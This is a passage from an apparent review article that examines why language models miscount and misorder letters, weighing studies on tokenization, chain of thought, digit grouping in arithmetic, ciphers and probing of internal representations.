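Xu and Ma then tried to expose the letters indirectly, by putting dashes, spaces or commas between them or by altering the word, for instance by swapping two letters or deleting one. They also did so directly, by overriding the tokenizer so that the model received the word as one token per letter and the rest of the question as its usual tokens. None of the altered inputs helped every model, and with forced letter tokens, accuracy stayed about the same or fell. Xu and Ma concluded that the tokenization explanation is wrong.

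This is good evidence against the simplest version of that explanation, but the test had little chance of detecting a benefit. Xu and Ma picked the letter to count at random from the letters of each word, and it occurred 1.22 times on average. Since it always occurred at least once, the right answer was "1" for at least 78% of the questions. All eight open models would therefore have scored higher by answering "1" every time. Llama 3 8B, for example, found two a's in "confusable", which has one. If a model gives wrong answers even for letters that occur once, it may not be counting at all, so better access to the letters wouldn't help. GPT-4o was more capable, but OpenAI's interface accepts text, not token numbers, so outsiders can separate its letters only by adding characters.

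The wording of the question also affected accuracy. Llama 3 scored 34.6% with the original question, 55.4% with "Can you count the number of..." and 22.4% with a longer prompt written by Anthropic's prompt-improvement tool. Because accuracy varied by 33 points between wordings, a comparison of two tokenizations under one wording is weak evidence of how they would compare under another. Xu and Ma nevertheless infer from such results that the failures have nothing to do with phrasing, because no rewording helped consistently.

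The models improved much more when they reasoned before answering. All four reasoning methods that Xu and Ma tried raised accuracy, including ordinary chain of thought and a majority vote over several attempts. They describe GPT-4o's results with reasoning as perfect in one place and as "approaching 100%" in another. Its success with chain of thought shows that ordinary tokens don't prevent GPT-4o from counting letters in English words, though it doesn't identify what caused the original failures. Llama 3 also gave the right answer for "confusable" after spelling the word out.

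Xu and Ma describe separate tests of letter tokens and reasoning, but no test that combines them. The combination matters in the second study.

### Distinct letters and spelled-out film reviews

Xu and Ma also reject two other explanations. One is based on Yehudai and colleagues' theory that counting gets harder when a sequence contains too many distinct items for the size of the model's vectors. Xu and Ma gave GPT-4o and Llama 3 words of 8 or 12 letters and found no clear relationship between the number of distinct letters and accuracy. When they fixed the number of distinct letters and varied the length, accuracy fell for words longer than ten letters.

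They call the explanation incorrect, and they are right about English words, but the theory's limits only concern sequences with far more distinct items. The drop in longer words could instead come from repeated letters. If the number of distinct letters stays fixed, a longer word has to repeat its letters more often, and Fu and colleagues found that repeated letters best predicted miscounting.

The other explanation is that models have been trained on too little letter-level text. To test it, Xu and Ma took three sentiment datasets, two of film reviews and one of tweets, and spelled the texts out as individual characters. With ordinary text, the models told positive from negative reviews more than 90% of the time. They did slightly worse on the spelled-out versions but remained far above chance. Xu and Ma take this as evidence that the models can reason about characters despite little training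 on text in this form.

However, classifying a review doesn't require exact knowledge of its letters. A model that recognizes "terrible" and "boring" in a long review can classify it correctly even if it misreads every tenth word, whereas one misread letter can make a count wrong. Classifying a spelled-out review also requires the model to get from letters to words, while counting letters in an ordinary question requires it to get from a word's tokens to its letters.

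In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide evidence that a model can identify a word from letter tokens without being able to tell that it is spelled correctly. They gave Llama 3.1 8B common English words with one token per letter and asked it to repeat each word, correcting any typos. Both the base model and the chat version succeeded more than 90% of the time. They then asked which of two words was misspelled, pairing a misspelling in its ordinary tokens, such as "farme", with the correct word, "farmer", in letter tokens. The base model chose correctly 48% of the time and the chat version 56%, when guessing would give 50%.

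Exact information about the letters should have been enough for Llama to tell that "farmer" is spelled correctly. Llama may have identified the letters correctly but treated the unusual tokens as an error. Still, a model that can recover a word from its letters evidently can't always judge the word's spelling, so success on the sentiment test is weak evidence that a model identifies letters precisely enough to count them.

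### A gain that needs two changes

Zhang and colleagues tested separating the letters and writing out the count, alone and together, on random strings of a's and b's. When GPT-4o mini counted the a's in strings of 20 to 30 letters, separating the letters alone raised accuracy only from 15.1% to 15.8%, and writing out the count alone lowered it to 9.1%.

If the two effects were independent and simply added up, accuracy with both changes would have been 9.8%. It was 81.6%, and the difference is the interaction:

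$$(81.6 - 9.1) - (15.8 - 15.1) = 72.5 - 0.7 = 71.8$$

So separating the letters added 72.5 points when the model kept a written count and almost nothing when it didn't. Multiplying the two effects instead of adding them gives nearly the same expectation, 9.5%. The pattern also held for other letters. For strings of the same length, the interaction was 64.4 points for b's, and in strings of e's and z's it was 64.4 for e's and 52.8 for z's.

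Neither missing letter information nor a lack of computation alone explains the failure. Counting in writing works only if the model names each letter correctly as it counts. When the letters are joined, it must first work out which letters each token contains.

In one of Zhang and colleagues' published transcripts, the model had to count the a's in "bbaabbbabbbbbaaabbbb", which has six. It went through the string character by character, increased its count whenever it wrote an a, and arrived at five. It correctly counted the a's it had written, but it had misread the string. It wrote only two a's for the run of three near the end and listed only 18 characters, although the string has 20.

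Such slips may also explain why a written count made accuracy worse. If a's and b's are equally likely, always answering 12 for strings of 25 letters will be right about 15% of the time. The two scores near 15% may reflect rough guessing, and a model that copies the string with one letter missing can do worse than always answering 12. Separation alone may also have made answers slightly closer without making many more of them exact. In strings of 10 to 20 letters, where the task was easier, each change helped by itself.

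The errors are consistent with the model missing letters inside tokens. When GPT-4o mini wrote out its count of the a's in joined strings of 30 to 40 letters, all its errors were undercounts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it overlooked a's in tokens such as "abaa". When the letters were separated, it sometimes counted too many, but most errors were undercounts of one to three.

### What the separators changed

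Zhang and colleagues couldn't set GPT-4o mini's tokens directly, so they separated the letters with other characters, in three formats. A space or a comma usually forms a single token with the letter next to it, so they also tried putting each letter in quotation marks with commas in between, which makes each letter its own token. The table gives accuracy for strings of 20 to 30 letters with a written count, including for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another model from 2024.

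| Format | GPT-4o mini, a's | GPT-4o mini, b's | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined: abba | 9% | 9% | 62% |
| Spaces: a b b a | 25% | 34% | 80% |
| Commas: a, b, b, a | 39% | 56% | 93% |
| Quotation marks: "a", "b", "b", "a" | 82% | 90% | 88% |

With spaces between letters, no token contains more than one letter, which is what the model needs according to the tokenization explanation. Yet for a's, adding spaces accounts for only 16 of the 73 points that GPT-4o mini gained. The other 57 came from switching from spaces to quotation marks.

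Zhang and colleagues argue that the model still has to know that a token made of a space and an "a" contains an "a". They also suspect that common letters are harder to count because they have other meanings, such as "a" as an article. That could worsen the results for a's, but switching from spaces to quotation marks helped just as much with b's.

The quoted format also resembles a list in a programming language, and models are often trained on code that processes such lists one item at a time. It also makes the input longer, which gives the network more positions at which to compute. Claude did better with plain commas than with quotation marks, and Zhang and colleagues think it made mistakes because its answers in the quoted format were much longer. It is therefore difficult to say how much of GPT-4o mini's gain came from the token boundaries.

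The instructions also affected accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues told the model exactly what to write at each step, it counted the a's correctly in 56% of quoted strings of 30 to 40 letters. When they asked it only to think step by step, it did so in 35%.

A model that knows how an English word is spelled can write out the letters itself, so it doesn't need them in the input. This probably helped GPT-4o, a stronger model with the same tokenizer as GPT-4o mini, get nearly all of Xu and Ma's words right when it reasoned, even though it received them as ordinary tokens.

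### Changing only the tokens

Zheng and colleagues avoided the problems with separators by giving the new tokens directly to open models. Their main finding was that models perform surprisingly well with tokenizations they were not trained on. With one token per letter, Qwen 2.5 7B kept an average of 91% of its usual performance across 20 benchmarks, while Llama 3.1 8B kept 79% and OLMo 2 7B 62%. Most of these benchmarks did not test spelling.

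They then designed four tasks on which a different tokenization might help, and tested them on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model.

| Task | Ordinary tokens | Changed tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Count a word's most common letter | 66.5% | 73.5% |
| Write words whose initials spell a given string | 49.7% | 57.4% |
| Choose the right description of a piece of code | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| Add or subtract 10-digit numbers | 36.5% | 70.2% |

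The first three tasks used one token per letter, and the last used different groups of digits. The counting test had 1,001 questions, so a gain of 7 points is unlikely to be luck. The text had no extra characters, so the gain must somehow come from the new tokens. Letter tokens generally worsen Llama's performance, so the benefit of having the letters may have been greater than 7 points.

The larger gain on code is harder to explain. Zheng and colleagues suggest that letter tokens gave the model more direct access to spelling, but a reader can usually tell what a program does without examining its individual letters. Splitting the code into letters also gave the model many more positions at which to process it, and this alone may have helped. If so, it could also explain some of the gain in counting.

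Letter tokens didn't help with every task involving letters. The 20 benchmarks included CUTE, which tests whether models can manipulate characters, words and sentences. With letter tokens, Llama's CUTE score fell 15.3 points from 68.0%. That score combines the character tasks with the others, so Llama may have done better on the character tasks than it did overall.

Why did Llama 3.1 8B improve when Xu and Ma found no gain for Llama 3 8B, its close predecessor? Several differences could be responsible:

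- Zheng and colleagues asked about the most common letter in each word, while Xu and Ma picked a letter at random. Questions about repeated letters are harder to answer by guessing "1".
- Zheng and colleagues took their words from Llama's vocabulary, where each is a single token. Splitting them into letters was therefore a bigger change than it would be for a word that already had several tokens.
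- Llama 3.1 started from 66.5%, while Llama 3 started from 34.6% and seems not to have counted reliably in the first place.

Running both sets of questions on both models would show which of these matters most.

### What it means if letter tokens don't help

If a model can count letters and fails only because tokenization hides them, splitting a word into single letters should fix its errors. Xu and Ma's null result is therefore evidence that these models lack more than access to the letters.

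Tokenization could still be the cause when a model miscounts the letters of a word given to it letter by letter. In the training data of a model that uses subword tokens, "strawberry" appears as one to three tokens nearly every time. Single letters appear mostly in initials, lists and spelled-out words, and the model may never have had to learn to count the r's in a series of letter tokens. If it never learned this, giving it letter tokens at test time won't provide the skill, even though it lacks the skill because of subword training. Testing this explanation requires changing the tokens during training.

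The network may also turn the letters back into a word. Zheng and colleagues cite other research suggesting that models combine unusual token sequences into a representation of the whole word. A model that does this could then answer from the same information about "strawberry" as it would have with ordinary tokens.

When Zheng and colleagues gave letter tokens to base versions of OLMo 2 and Llama, the models produced garbled text such as "Yoou" and "haviin", while the chat versions wrote fluently. Zheng and colleagues think that both kinds of model interpret the input as full of misspellings, but that a base model continues in the same style while a chat model has learned to reply in normal English. A base model's poor score with letter tokens may therefore be weak evidence of how well it can count.

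How much an unfamiliar tokenization lowers performance also depends on the language. Ghosh and Jyothi tested three open models in 27 languages in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (July 2026). None of the six tasks involved counting letters, so the results show how letter tokens affect performance in general. Scores fell by 41% for Llama 3.1 8B, 16% for Qwen3 8B and 21% for Gemma 3 12B, relative to each model's scores with ordinary tokens. They fell less in English than in most other languages.

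Letter tokens make the input much longer, which could explain the drop in performance. To test this, Ghosh and Jyothi also gave the models random non-canonical splits with almost the same number of tokens as the ordinary ones. On a set of science questions, most of the performance loss from random splits remained. Unfamiliar token boundaries therefore hurt performance even when the input is of normal length, and in any counting test this could hide a benefit from giving each letter its own token.

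Random splits hurt larger models' performance somewhat less. On a reading comprehension test, performance fell by 14.6% for Qwen3 4B and 10.8% for Qwen3 14B. If this trend continues, even larger models should be better suited to letter-token experiments, because a lack of improvement would be less likely to come from difficulty processing the input.

Ghosh and Jyothi excluded several languages, including Bengali, Tamil and Telugu, from their main comparison because Qwen's ordinary tokenizer already splits them almost into single characters. Qwen has therefore seen character-level tokens in these languages throughout its training. Having it count characters in them would be an interesting test, because the input is both familiar and finely split. The comparison with English would still be imperfect, since Qwen has probably seen much less text in these languages.

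If a model does better when it reads text letter by letter, that result is easier to interpret than a null result, because unfamiliar token boundaries should usually make a task harder. But the improvement shows only that the form of the input contributed to the errors. With ordinary tokens, the model may still have had information about the letters in a form that was harder to use.

### Errors that follow the grouping of digits

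Arithmetic is a clearer case in which changing the tokens changed the errors. People group the digits of a long number in threes from the right, as in 8,302,080. The tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 groups them in threes from the left, so it splits 8302080 into 830, 208 and 0. Singh and Strouse (2024) found in *Tokenization counts* that inserting commas makes the tokenizer group the digits from the right, because no token contains both a digit and a comma.

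After eight worked examples, the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to add numbers of seven to nine digits. With commas in the numbers, accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4.

Commas change more than the grouping, as separators do in letter counting, but Singh and Strouse tested other explanations. Dollar signs, hash signs, full stops and spaces worked about as well as commas in the same places, so familiarity with commas wasn't the main reason. Moving the separators to the left-to-right boundaries kept the input the same length, but accuracy didn't recover and often fell, so the number of tokens wasn't the main reason either.

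One of their examples shows why the grouping matters:

| | Grouped from the left | Grouped from the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 · 208 · 0 | 8 · 302 · 080 |
| Second number | 352 · 945 · 6 | 3 · 529 · 456 |
| Sum | 118 · 315 · 36 | 11 · 831 · 536 |

When digits are grouped from the right, each group in the answer is the sum of the two groups above it, apart from any carried digits. When they are grouped from the left, the first groups add up to 1,182, and a carried 1 makes this 1,183. But the first token of the answer holds only 118, so the 3 moves into the next token and every later digit shifts with it. This shift happens whenever the answer is longer than both of the numbers being added, and only then.

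If the grouping causes the errors, they should be concentrated in problems with longer answers and begin at the fourth digit. Singh and Strouse found almost exactly this pattern when they tested GPT-3.5 on 1,300 problems. With digits grouped from the left, it got only 8.25% of the problems with longer answers right. In nearly all its wrong answers to these problems, the first three digits were correct and the fourth was wrong. On the remaining problems, it did about as well as it did with digits grouped from the right. The number of carries, which makes addition harder for people, had no clear effect.

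Most of the few remaining errors also followed the token boundaries. When digits were grouped from the right, GPT-3.5 got 25 of the 1,300 problems wrong, and in 24 of those the last digit of a token was off by one. Grouping from the left put the boundaries in different places, but off-by-one errors still fell almost entirely on the last digit of a token.

GPT-3.5 could convert between the two groupings if it wrote the result down. When worked examples showed it how to repeat a problem with the digits grouped from the right before solving it, it did almost as well as when it received the problem in that form. It improved much less when it wrote only the answer that way. The model needed the whole problem grouped from the right, and it didn't regroup the digits internally.

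Among the later models that Singh and Strouse tested, the effect was just as strong in newer versions of GPT-3.5, much weaker in the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and stronger again in GPT-4 Turbo, which they presume to be a smaller model. Zheng and colleagues found a similar effect in Llama 3.1 8B, whose tokenizer also groups digits from the left. Regrouping them from the right nearly doubled the model's accuracy on 10-digit sums and differences. They changed the tokens directly, without adding commas, so separators can't have caused the improvement.

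Regrouping digits is a fairer test than splitting words into letters, because tokens like 302 and 831 are common in training data and the model has learned to add them. The new grouping only lines them up. Splitting a word into letters gives the model information it normally lacks, but in a form it has had little reason to learn to use.

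## Spelling words out and reversing them

Many models that miscount letters are good at spelling. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues asked the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to spell 1,000 single-token words. GPT-4 spelled 99.9% correctly, and its only mistake was "beckend" for "backend". GPT-3.5 spelled 99.8% correctly, leaving aside answers that separated the letters with hyphens instead of spaces. Open models vary more. In Hiraoka and Inui's spelling test, Llama 3 8B scored 94.4% and Amber scored 58.9%.

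Models that spell words well often fail when asked about a single letter in a word or to reorder its letters.

### Good spelling, poor answers about letters

*Enhancing LLM Character-Level Manipulation via Divide and Conquer* (Xiong, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports this gap in Gemma 2 9B, a 2024 model. The model spelled 97.4% of 814 single-token English words correctly. But when asked whether a word contained a given letter, it often wrongly answered yes. For some letters, wrong yeses outnumbered correct ones, by more than ten to one in the worst case.

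That ratio can make a model look worse than it is when the letter is rare. Suppose only 8 of the 814 words contain a z. A model that detects all 8 but also reports a z in 84 other words has a ratio of 10.5 to 1, yet it still answers 90% of the questions correctly. The bias towards yes is probably real, though, since GPT-J also showed it in MW and JB's tests.

When asked whether "hello" contains an a, Llama 3.1 8B answered yes, then went through the five letters and noted each time that the letter was not an a. It still concluded that the a was the fifth letter. The correct spelling was already in its output, so tokenization can't explain why it kept its answer. It had answered yes before listing the letters, much as ChatGPT had answered "two" before counting the r's in "straw" and "berry".

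Xiong and colleagues also asked models to edit the 1,000 most common English words by deleting every instance of a letter, inserting another letter after it, or replacing it. The table compares a prompt containing one worked example with a procedure in which the model spells the word with spaces, edits the list of letters, and joins them again.

| Model | Delete | Insert | Replace |
|---|---|---|---|
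| GPT-3.5 | 88% → 95% | 16% → 90% | 66% → 94% |
| GPT-4o mini | 84% → 92% | 38% → 81% | 66% → 92% |
| Llama 3 8B | 47% → 72% | 7% → 64% | 15% → 73% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 46% → 77% | 6% → 51% | 29% → 69% |

Xiong and colleagues mainly blame tokenization for the poor scores with the ordinary prompt. But all three edits require knowing where the letter occurs in the word. GPT-3.5 deleted letters correctly 88% of the time, so it could usually find them, but it got only 16% of the insertions right. Insertion instructions are easy to misread because they mention two letters, but replacement instructions also mention two.

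Some of the difficulty lies in writing the answer. Accuracy by stage was 99.3% for spelling the word, 89.6% for editing the letters and 63.6% for joining them into a word. Some mistakes resembled autocorrection, with the model writing "include" instead of "iclude" and "chat" instead of "chac". Subword tokenization may contribute, because the model has to write "iclude" in tokens that rarely follow each other. But a preference for real words would cause the same errors even in a model that wrote single letters.

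The type of intermediate step also matters. When Xiong and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 only to reason step by step, its accuracy on insertions fell to 5%.

### How a model gets from a token to its letters

Hiraoka and Inui studied the internal computation of four open models as they spell. They conclude that a model gets the first letter largely from the token's embedding but has to recover the later letters in its layers.

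To find out where this happens, Hiraoka and Inui trained probes on the vector at the position just before each letter. For the third letter of "token", for example, the input ends with "token : t o" and the probe has to predict k. In the three models other than Amber, the probes did fairly well in the early layers, worse in the middle ones, and then suddenly much better. They call the layer with the sharpest rise the breakthrough. In Llama 3 8B, it comes about 45% of the way through the network. In Gemma 7B it comes later, and in Amber the rise is smaller.

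They then looked for individual neurons in the MLPs that help produce the right letter. Let $\bar{w}$ be a neuron's activation on some input, and $P(a)$ the probability that the model gives the correct letter when the activation is set to $a$. The neuron's score is

$$\frac{\bar{w}}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20} P'\!\left(\frac{k}{20}\,\bar{w}\right)$$

where $P'$ is the slope of $P$. The sum follows the probability as the neuron goes from silent to its actual activation in 20 steps, so the score is roughly $P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$, the probability that the letter owes to this neuron.

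Neurons that scored in the top 1% on at least 750 of 1,000 tokens were mostly in the middle layers for the first letter and mostly near the end of the network for later letters. In Llama 3 8B, ablating the 100 most influential neurons for the first or second letter lowered accuracy slightly, while ablating those for the third, fourth or fifth letter lowered it more.

Hiraoka and Inui also measured how strongly each layer attends to the token that the model is spelling. In every model but Amber, this attention was strongest at the breakthrough layer. It looks as if attention brings information about the letter from the token to the current position around the middle of the network, and the remaining layers prepare the model to write it.

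### What the breakthrough does and doesn't locate

The probes read the position where the model is about to write a letter. At the last layer, the model's output matrix has to read that letter from the same vector, so a probe should succeed there whenever the model spells correctly. Accuracy therefore has to rise by that layer. The breakthrough shows roughly when the letter reaches this position, but not where the model stored it. The letter may have been at the token's position from the start, in a form that the embedding probes couldn't read.

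In the 16 models that Acharya and colleagues studied, the embedding already contained 73% of what a linear probe could read about a word's last letter at the word's final token. For the first letter, it contained only 53% to 56%, and the middle layers added the rest. So the layers do add some letter information at the word, even in a sentence with no question about spelling. These probes didn't test the letters in between, which are the letters a breakthrough would have to explain.

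Another problem is that the letters already written help to predict the next one. After "s t r a w b e r r", anyone can guess the y without looking back at the word. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that the neurons for later letters predict from context like this, which would also explain why the models spelled tokens of 14 letters about as well as tokens of 5. But context can't account for every letter. After the initial l of "libert", one of the test tokens, only the token itself indicates that the next letter is an i. Training the same probes on runs in which an uninformative token replaces the target would show how much comes from context.

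Acharya and colleagues' results suggest that the late rise doesn't depend on letters already written. They probed the end of prompts such as "The last letter of the word 'cat' is", before the model had written anything. They found an early peak at about 10% of the network's depth, similar in height across models, and then a rise in the second half that was much larger in bigger models. The last letter was harder to read at the end of the prompt than at the word in Qwen3 0.6B (26 versus 31 percentage points above a baseline), but easier in Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters (43 versus 34). They leave open whether the late rise comes from computation, from combining the word's tokens, or from a change of format that makes the letter easier to read with a linear probe.

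If letters reach the answer position only around halfway through the network, a model that answers immediately has few layers left to count or reorder them there. It could still do some of this work at the word's own position, so this explanation is possible but not demonstrated. A model that writes the word out letter by letter gets a new pass through all its layers for each letter, and the letters already written show how far it has got. A model asked directly for the seventh letter of a word has no such record of its position.

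This is also relevant to GPT-4o's trouble locating letters in long tokens in CharBench. If models can spell long tokens about as well as short ones, they probably encode the letters of long tokens, and the difficulty is in picking out one letter without going through the others. The comparison is loose because Hiraoka and Inui tested models much smaller than GPT-4o.

### Reversing letters

Reversing a word is harder than spelling it because the model loses most of these aids. To reverse "strawberry", for example, GPT-4 has to turn the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry" into "yrreb", "wa" and "rts". In general, if a word has letters $x_1, \dots, x_n$, letter $i$ of the answer is

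$$y_i = x_{n+1-i}$$

To reverse "strawberry", a model must start from the end of the last token, and it needs the exact order of the letters in every token. The patterns it learned from ordinary spelling make the wrong continuations more likely. It also has to write "yrrebwarts" in tokens that it has rarely, if ever, produced in that order.

Researchers have measured letter reversal less often than counting. Rabe and colleagues tested two small models, and both failed to reverse a single word. They also gave the models two other tasks, with three worked examples each time.

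| Task | Standard embeddings | Embeddings with spelling built in |
|---|---|---|
| Count a letter | 12.6% | 27.4% |
| Name the letter at a given position | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Reverse the word | 0% | 0% |

They conclude that reversal takes algorithmic reasoning, not just access to the letters. That may be true, but the zeros are weak evidence for it. The better model named the letter at a given position only 16.2% of the time. If it had the same chance of getting each letter of a five-letter word right, it would get all five right with a probability of $0.162^5$, or about 1 in 9,000. It should therefore have failed on all 100 test words even if it could reverse letters perfectly.

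The form of the errors is more informative, and it doesn't look like the result of a gap in spelling knowledge. A model that tried to reverse "wheat" without knowing its spelling well should produce something like "taohw", but these models repeated the word forwards. Such small models may not have picked up the task from three examples, or the familiar word may have been a much more likely continuation than "taehw".

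In Karpathy's lecture, GPT-4 reversed ".DefaultCellStyle" after writing out its characters, so it only had to reverse a list. Testing whether models also have trouble with that step requires a reversal task in which tokenization doesn't hide the items to be reversed.

### Reversing words

*Embers of Autoregression* includes a reversal task that uses words rather than letters. The model receives a sentence with its words in reverse order and has to restore the original. It can copy each word without knowing how to spell it.

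McCoy and colleagues expected models to do better when the correct answer was a likely piece of text. They took 100 sentences from a news site and replaced some words with unlikely ones that had the same number of letters and tokens. They then made a third set by shuffling all but the first and last words of each altered sentence. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy when the answer was an original sentence and when it was a shuffled one.

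| Task | Original sentences | Shuffled sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the order of the words | 97% | 53% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Decode a cipher that shifts letters by 13 places | 51% | 13% |
| Translate from Pig Latin | 83% | 28% |

GPT-4's accuracy at reversing words fell by 44 points even though the words weren't longer and didn't have more tokens. One shuffled sentence should have begun "True, not was totally he pleased", but GPT-4 wrote "True, not was he totally pleased", which is slightly closer to normal English. Letters hidden by tokenization can't have caused this error, but a preference for likely text explains it well. The same preference could make a model write "wheat" instead of "taehw".

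McCoy and colleagues explain the effect with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})\; P(\text{output})$$

The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the input, and the second measures how common the answer is as text. When only one answer fits, its frequency shouldn't matter. But if the model's estimate of fit is uncertain, a common wrong answer can win. In one cipher test, the correct sentence ended with "a bridge of their owl", and GPT-4 wrote "own". Suppose its decoding favoured "owl" by 9 to 1, but the model's probability for "own" was 20 times as high based on the preceding words alone. Then "own" would win by 20 to 9.

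The probability effect therefore shows which wrong answers a model will tend to give, but not why it was uncertain. The uncertainty can't come from spelling in word reversal, but in a cipher the model might have misread a letter inside a token, which would make tokenization part of the cause.

### Ciphers, Pig Latin and acronyms

We can test whether the letters were the problem by comparing tasks that require almost the same letter knowledge but differ in how common they are. *Embers of Autoregression* has several such pairs, again with scores for GPT-4. In one pair, the common task is Pig Latin, which moves the consonants at the start of a word to its end and adds "-ay". The other is a version McCoy and colleagues invented that adds "-uv" instead.

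| Task | Common version | Rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | By 1 place: 82% | By 2 places: 2% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Ending in "-ay": 39% | Ending in "-uv": 13% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical: 80% | Reverse alphabetical: 32% |
| Sort numbers | Ascending: 82% | Descending: 80% |
| Form an acronym | From first letters: 76% | From second letters: 3% |

GPT-4 also decoded shifts of 3 places (76%) and 13 places (about half), but scored below 3% on every other shift. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common in web text. Decoding them required access to the letters of garbled words, and tokenization is unlikely to have hidden those letters only when the shift was 2. More likely, GPT-4 had learned a few particular ciphers and no general method. On a shift of 10, it sometimes produced a famous quotation unrelated to the input, such as the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy.

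The sorting results support the same conclusion. Alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order depend on the same letters, and reverse order isn't inherently harder, since GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in either direction. But the phrase "in alphabetical order" is about 150 times as common on the web as "in reverse alphabetical order". The Pig Latin comparison is less controlled, because the unusual ending also changes the tokens the model has to write.

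The acronym result fits the tokenization explanation best. GPT-4 had to join one letter from each of seven words, all of them two tokens long. It scored 76% when using first letters and 3% when using second letters. If its mistakes were independent, it got about 96% of first letters and 61% of second letters right. Hiraoka and Inui, using probes, also found second letters harder to read from embeddings than first letters. When the answer should have been "PARTIES", GPT-4 wrote "PLEEGET", which a preference for likely text would not favour. McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference in scores to how rare second-letter acronyms are, but their experiment can't separate the two explanations.

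Writing out one letter at a time also helps with shift ciphers. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), GPT-4 had to decode seven-letter words of two tokens each. It scored zero on most shifts when it answered directly, and 32% on average when prompted to decode letter by letter. So GPT-4 could recover many of the letters, but rarely used them successfully in a single step.

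GPT-4o also did better on likely text. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports that, for a shift of 12 and with the most favourable of three prompts, GPT-4o got 36% of natural texts exactly right and 20% of random ones. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B got none of the natural texts right.

### Does reasoning remove the effect?

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. It formed acronyms from first letters with 100% accuracy and from second letters with 99.9%, though it used far more tokens for the second letters. If tokenization caused GPT-4's failure on this task, it did so by making the letters hard to identify in one step, since o1-preview solved the task after more steps.

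Likely answers still had an advantage. When o1-preview decoded shift ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. It decoded shifts of 12 and 13 about equally well when the answer was a likely sentence, but did better on 13 when the answer was unlikely. When McCoy and colleagues made sorting harder by using only words that begin with i, o1-preview was much better at alphabetical than at reverse alphabetical order.

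OpenAI doesn't show users o1-preview's chain of thought, so outsiders can't tell whether the model misread letters or decoded a word correctly and then changed it to a more likely one. But o1-preview also still did worse on unlikely answers when reversing the order of words, a task that doesn't require knowing the letters inside each token. The model dates from September 2024, and newer reasoning models probably make fewer of these errors.

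## What happens inside models that miscount

Researchers who attribute a miscount to later computation have to show that the model had the right count, or at least the letters, and then find the step that made the answer wrong. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (April 2026) claims to do both for letter counting. Three studies from later that year look for a similar pattern in lists and passages where the model counts whole words, so letters hidden inside tokens can't cause the errors. Most of the models involved date from 2024, and none has more than 72 billion parameters.

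### Letter counts that a probe can read

Datta and colleagues tested models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so guessing would score 33%. The base models scored near that, and most chat versions scored around 40%.

They then trained a linear probe for each letter to predict how often it occurs. The table gives results for Qwen 2.5 3B. The probe predicts the letter's count in one token in the first row and in the whole word in the other two rows.

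| Where the probe reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A single token | Over 90% in the early layers |
| The last token of the word | Over 80% |
| The last token of the prompt | Under 80% |

Datta and colleagues conclude that the model encodes how many of each letter a token contains, adds these counts up across the word, and loses some of the information on the way to the position where it answers. The probes also worked on words that the model miscounted.

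The result for single tokens would fill a gap left by the embedding studies, none of which showed that a token's vector encodes how many r's the token contains. But the percentages are hard to interpret. The probes' possible answers were zero, one and every higher count for which there were 1,000 words. A rare letter may have only two possible answers, so that guessing is right half the time, while a common letter like e has more. The published averages mix these cases. Guessing may be even easier for single tokens. A word with one r that splits into three tokens supplies two tokens with no r, so always answering "zero" could score well. Datta and colleagues describe balancing the number of words with each count, but not the number of tokens.

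They ran no control tasks, because they kept training and test words separate. But as in Acharya and colleagues' study, words in the two sets could share tokens, and a probe could use word length as a clue. Length alone gave the right count only 44% of the time in that study, so it is unlikely to explain accuracies near 80%.

The last row matters most because the model writes its answer from that position. Even there, the probe did much better than the model. A simple classifier could recover a good deal of information about the count that the model made little use of in its answers.

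### Do the last layers suppress the right answer?

To find out where the count gets lost, Datta and colleagues applied the logit lens to about 100 prompts that each model got wrong. At each layer they measured the gap

$$\Delta_p = P(\text{model's answer}) - P(\text{correct answer})$$

The gap widened most in the last layers. In Qwen 2.5 3B, the second-to-last layer's MLP added about 4 percentage points, and the last layer's attention step and MLP added 9 and 8. In Llama 3.2 3B, the last MLP added 7.5 points, nearly all of the late increase. Datta and colleagues call these parts a negative circuit that suppresses the correct answer.

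However, the wrong digit's lead over the correct one would also widen without any suppression. The gap has to be positive at the end, because Datta and colleagues measured it only on wrong answers. In the earlier layers it is probably close to zero, since the logit lens tends to favour words or fragments there and gives every digit a tiny probability. Suppose a late layer gives "1" and the correct "3" a probability of 1% each, and the final output gives "1" 50% and "3" 25%. The gap has grown by 25 points, but the probability of "3" has also risen. Demonstrating an override would require finding that "3" was ahead at some layer and then fell behind. Datta and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

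Qwen answers "1" to nearly everything. Layers that push towards "1" help when the correct answer is 1, which was the case for a third of this test and would be most of the time with ordinary words. They look harmful here because two thirds of the correct answers were 2 or 3 and because the measurement leaves out the prompts that Qwen got right. The same default also explains the study's finding that models did worse on letters that appear at both the beginning and end of a word. Such a letter occurs at least twice, so a model that always answers "1" must get it wrong.

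Datta and colleagues also used activation patching. They paired prompts with different answers, such as the number of a's in "apple" and in "ada", and copied vectors from the first run into the second. If $\Delta$ is the score of the first prompt's correct answer minus the average score of its two main rivals, the effect of a patch is

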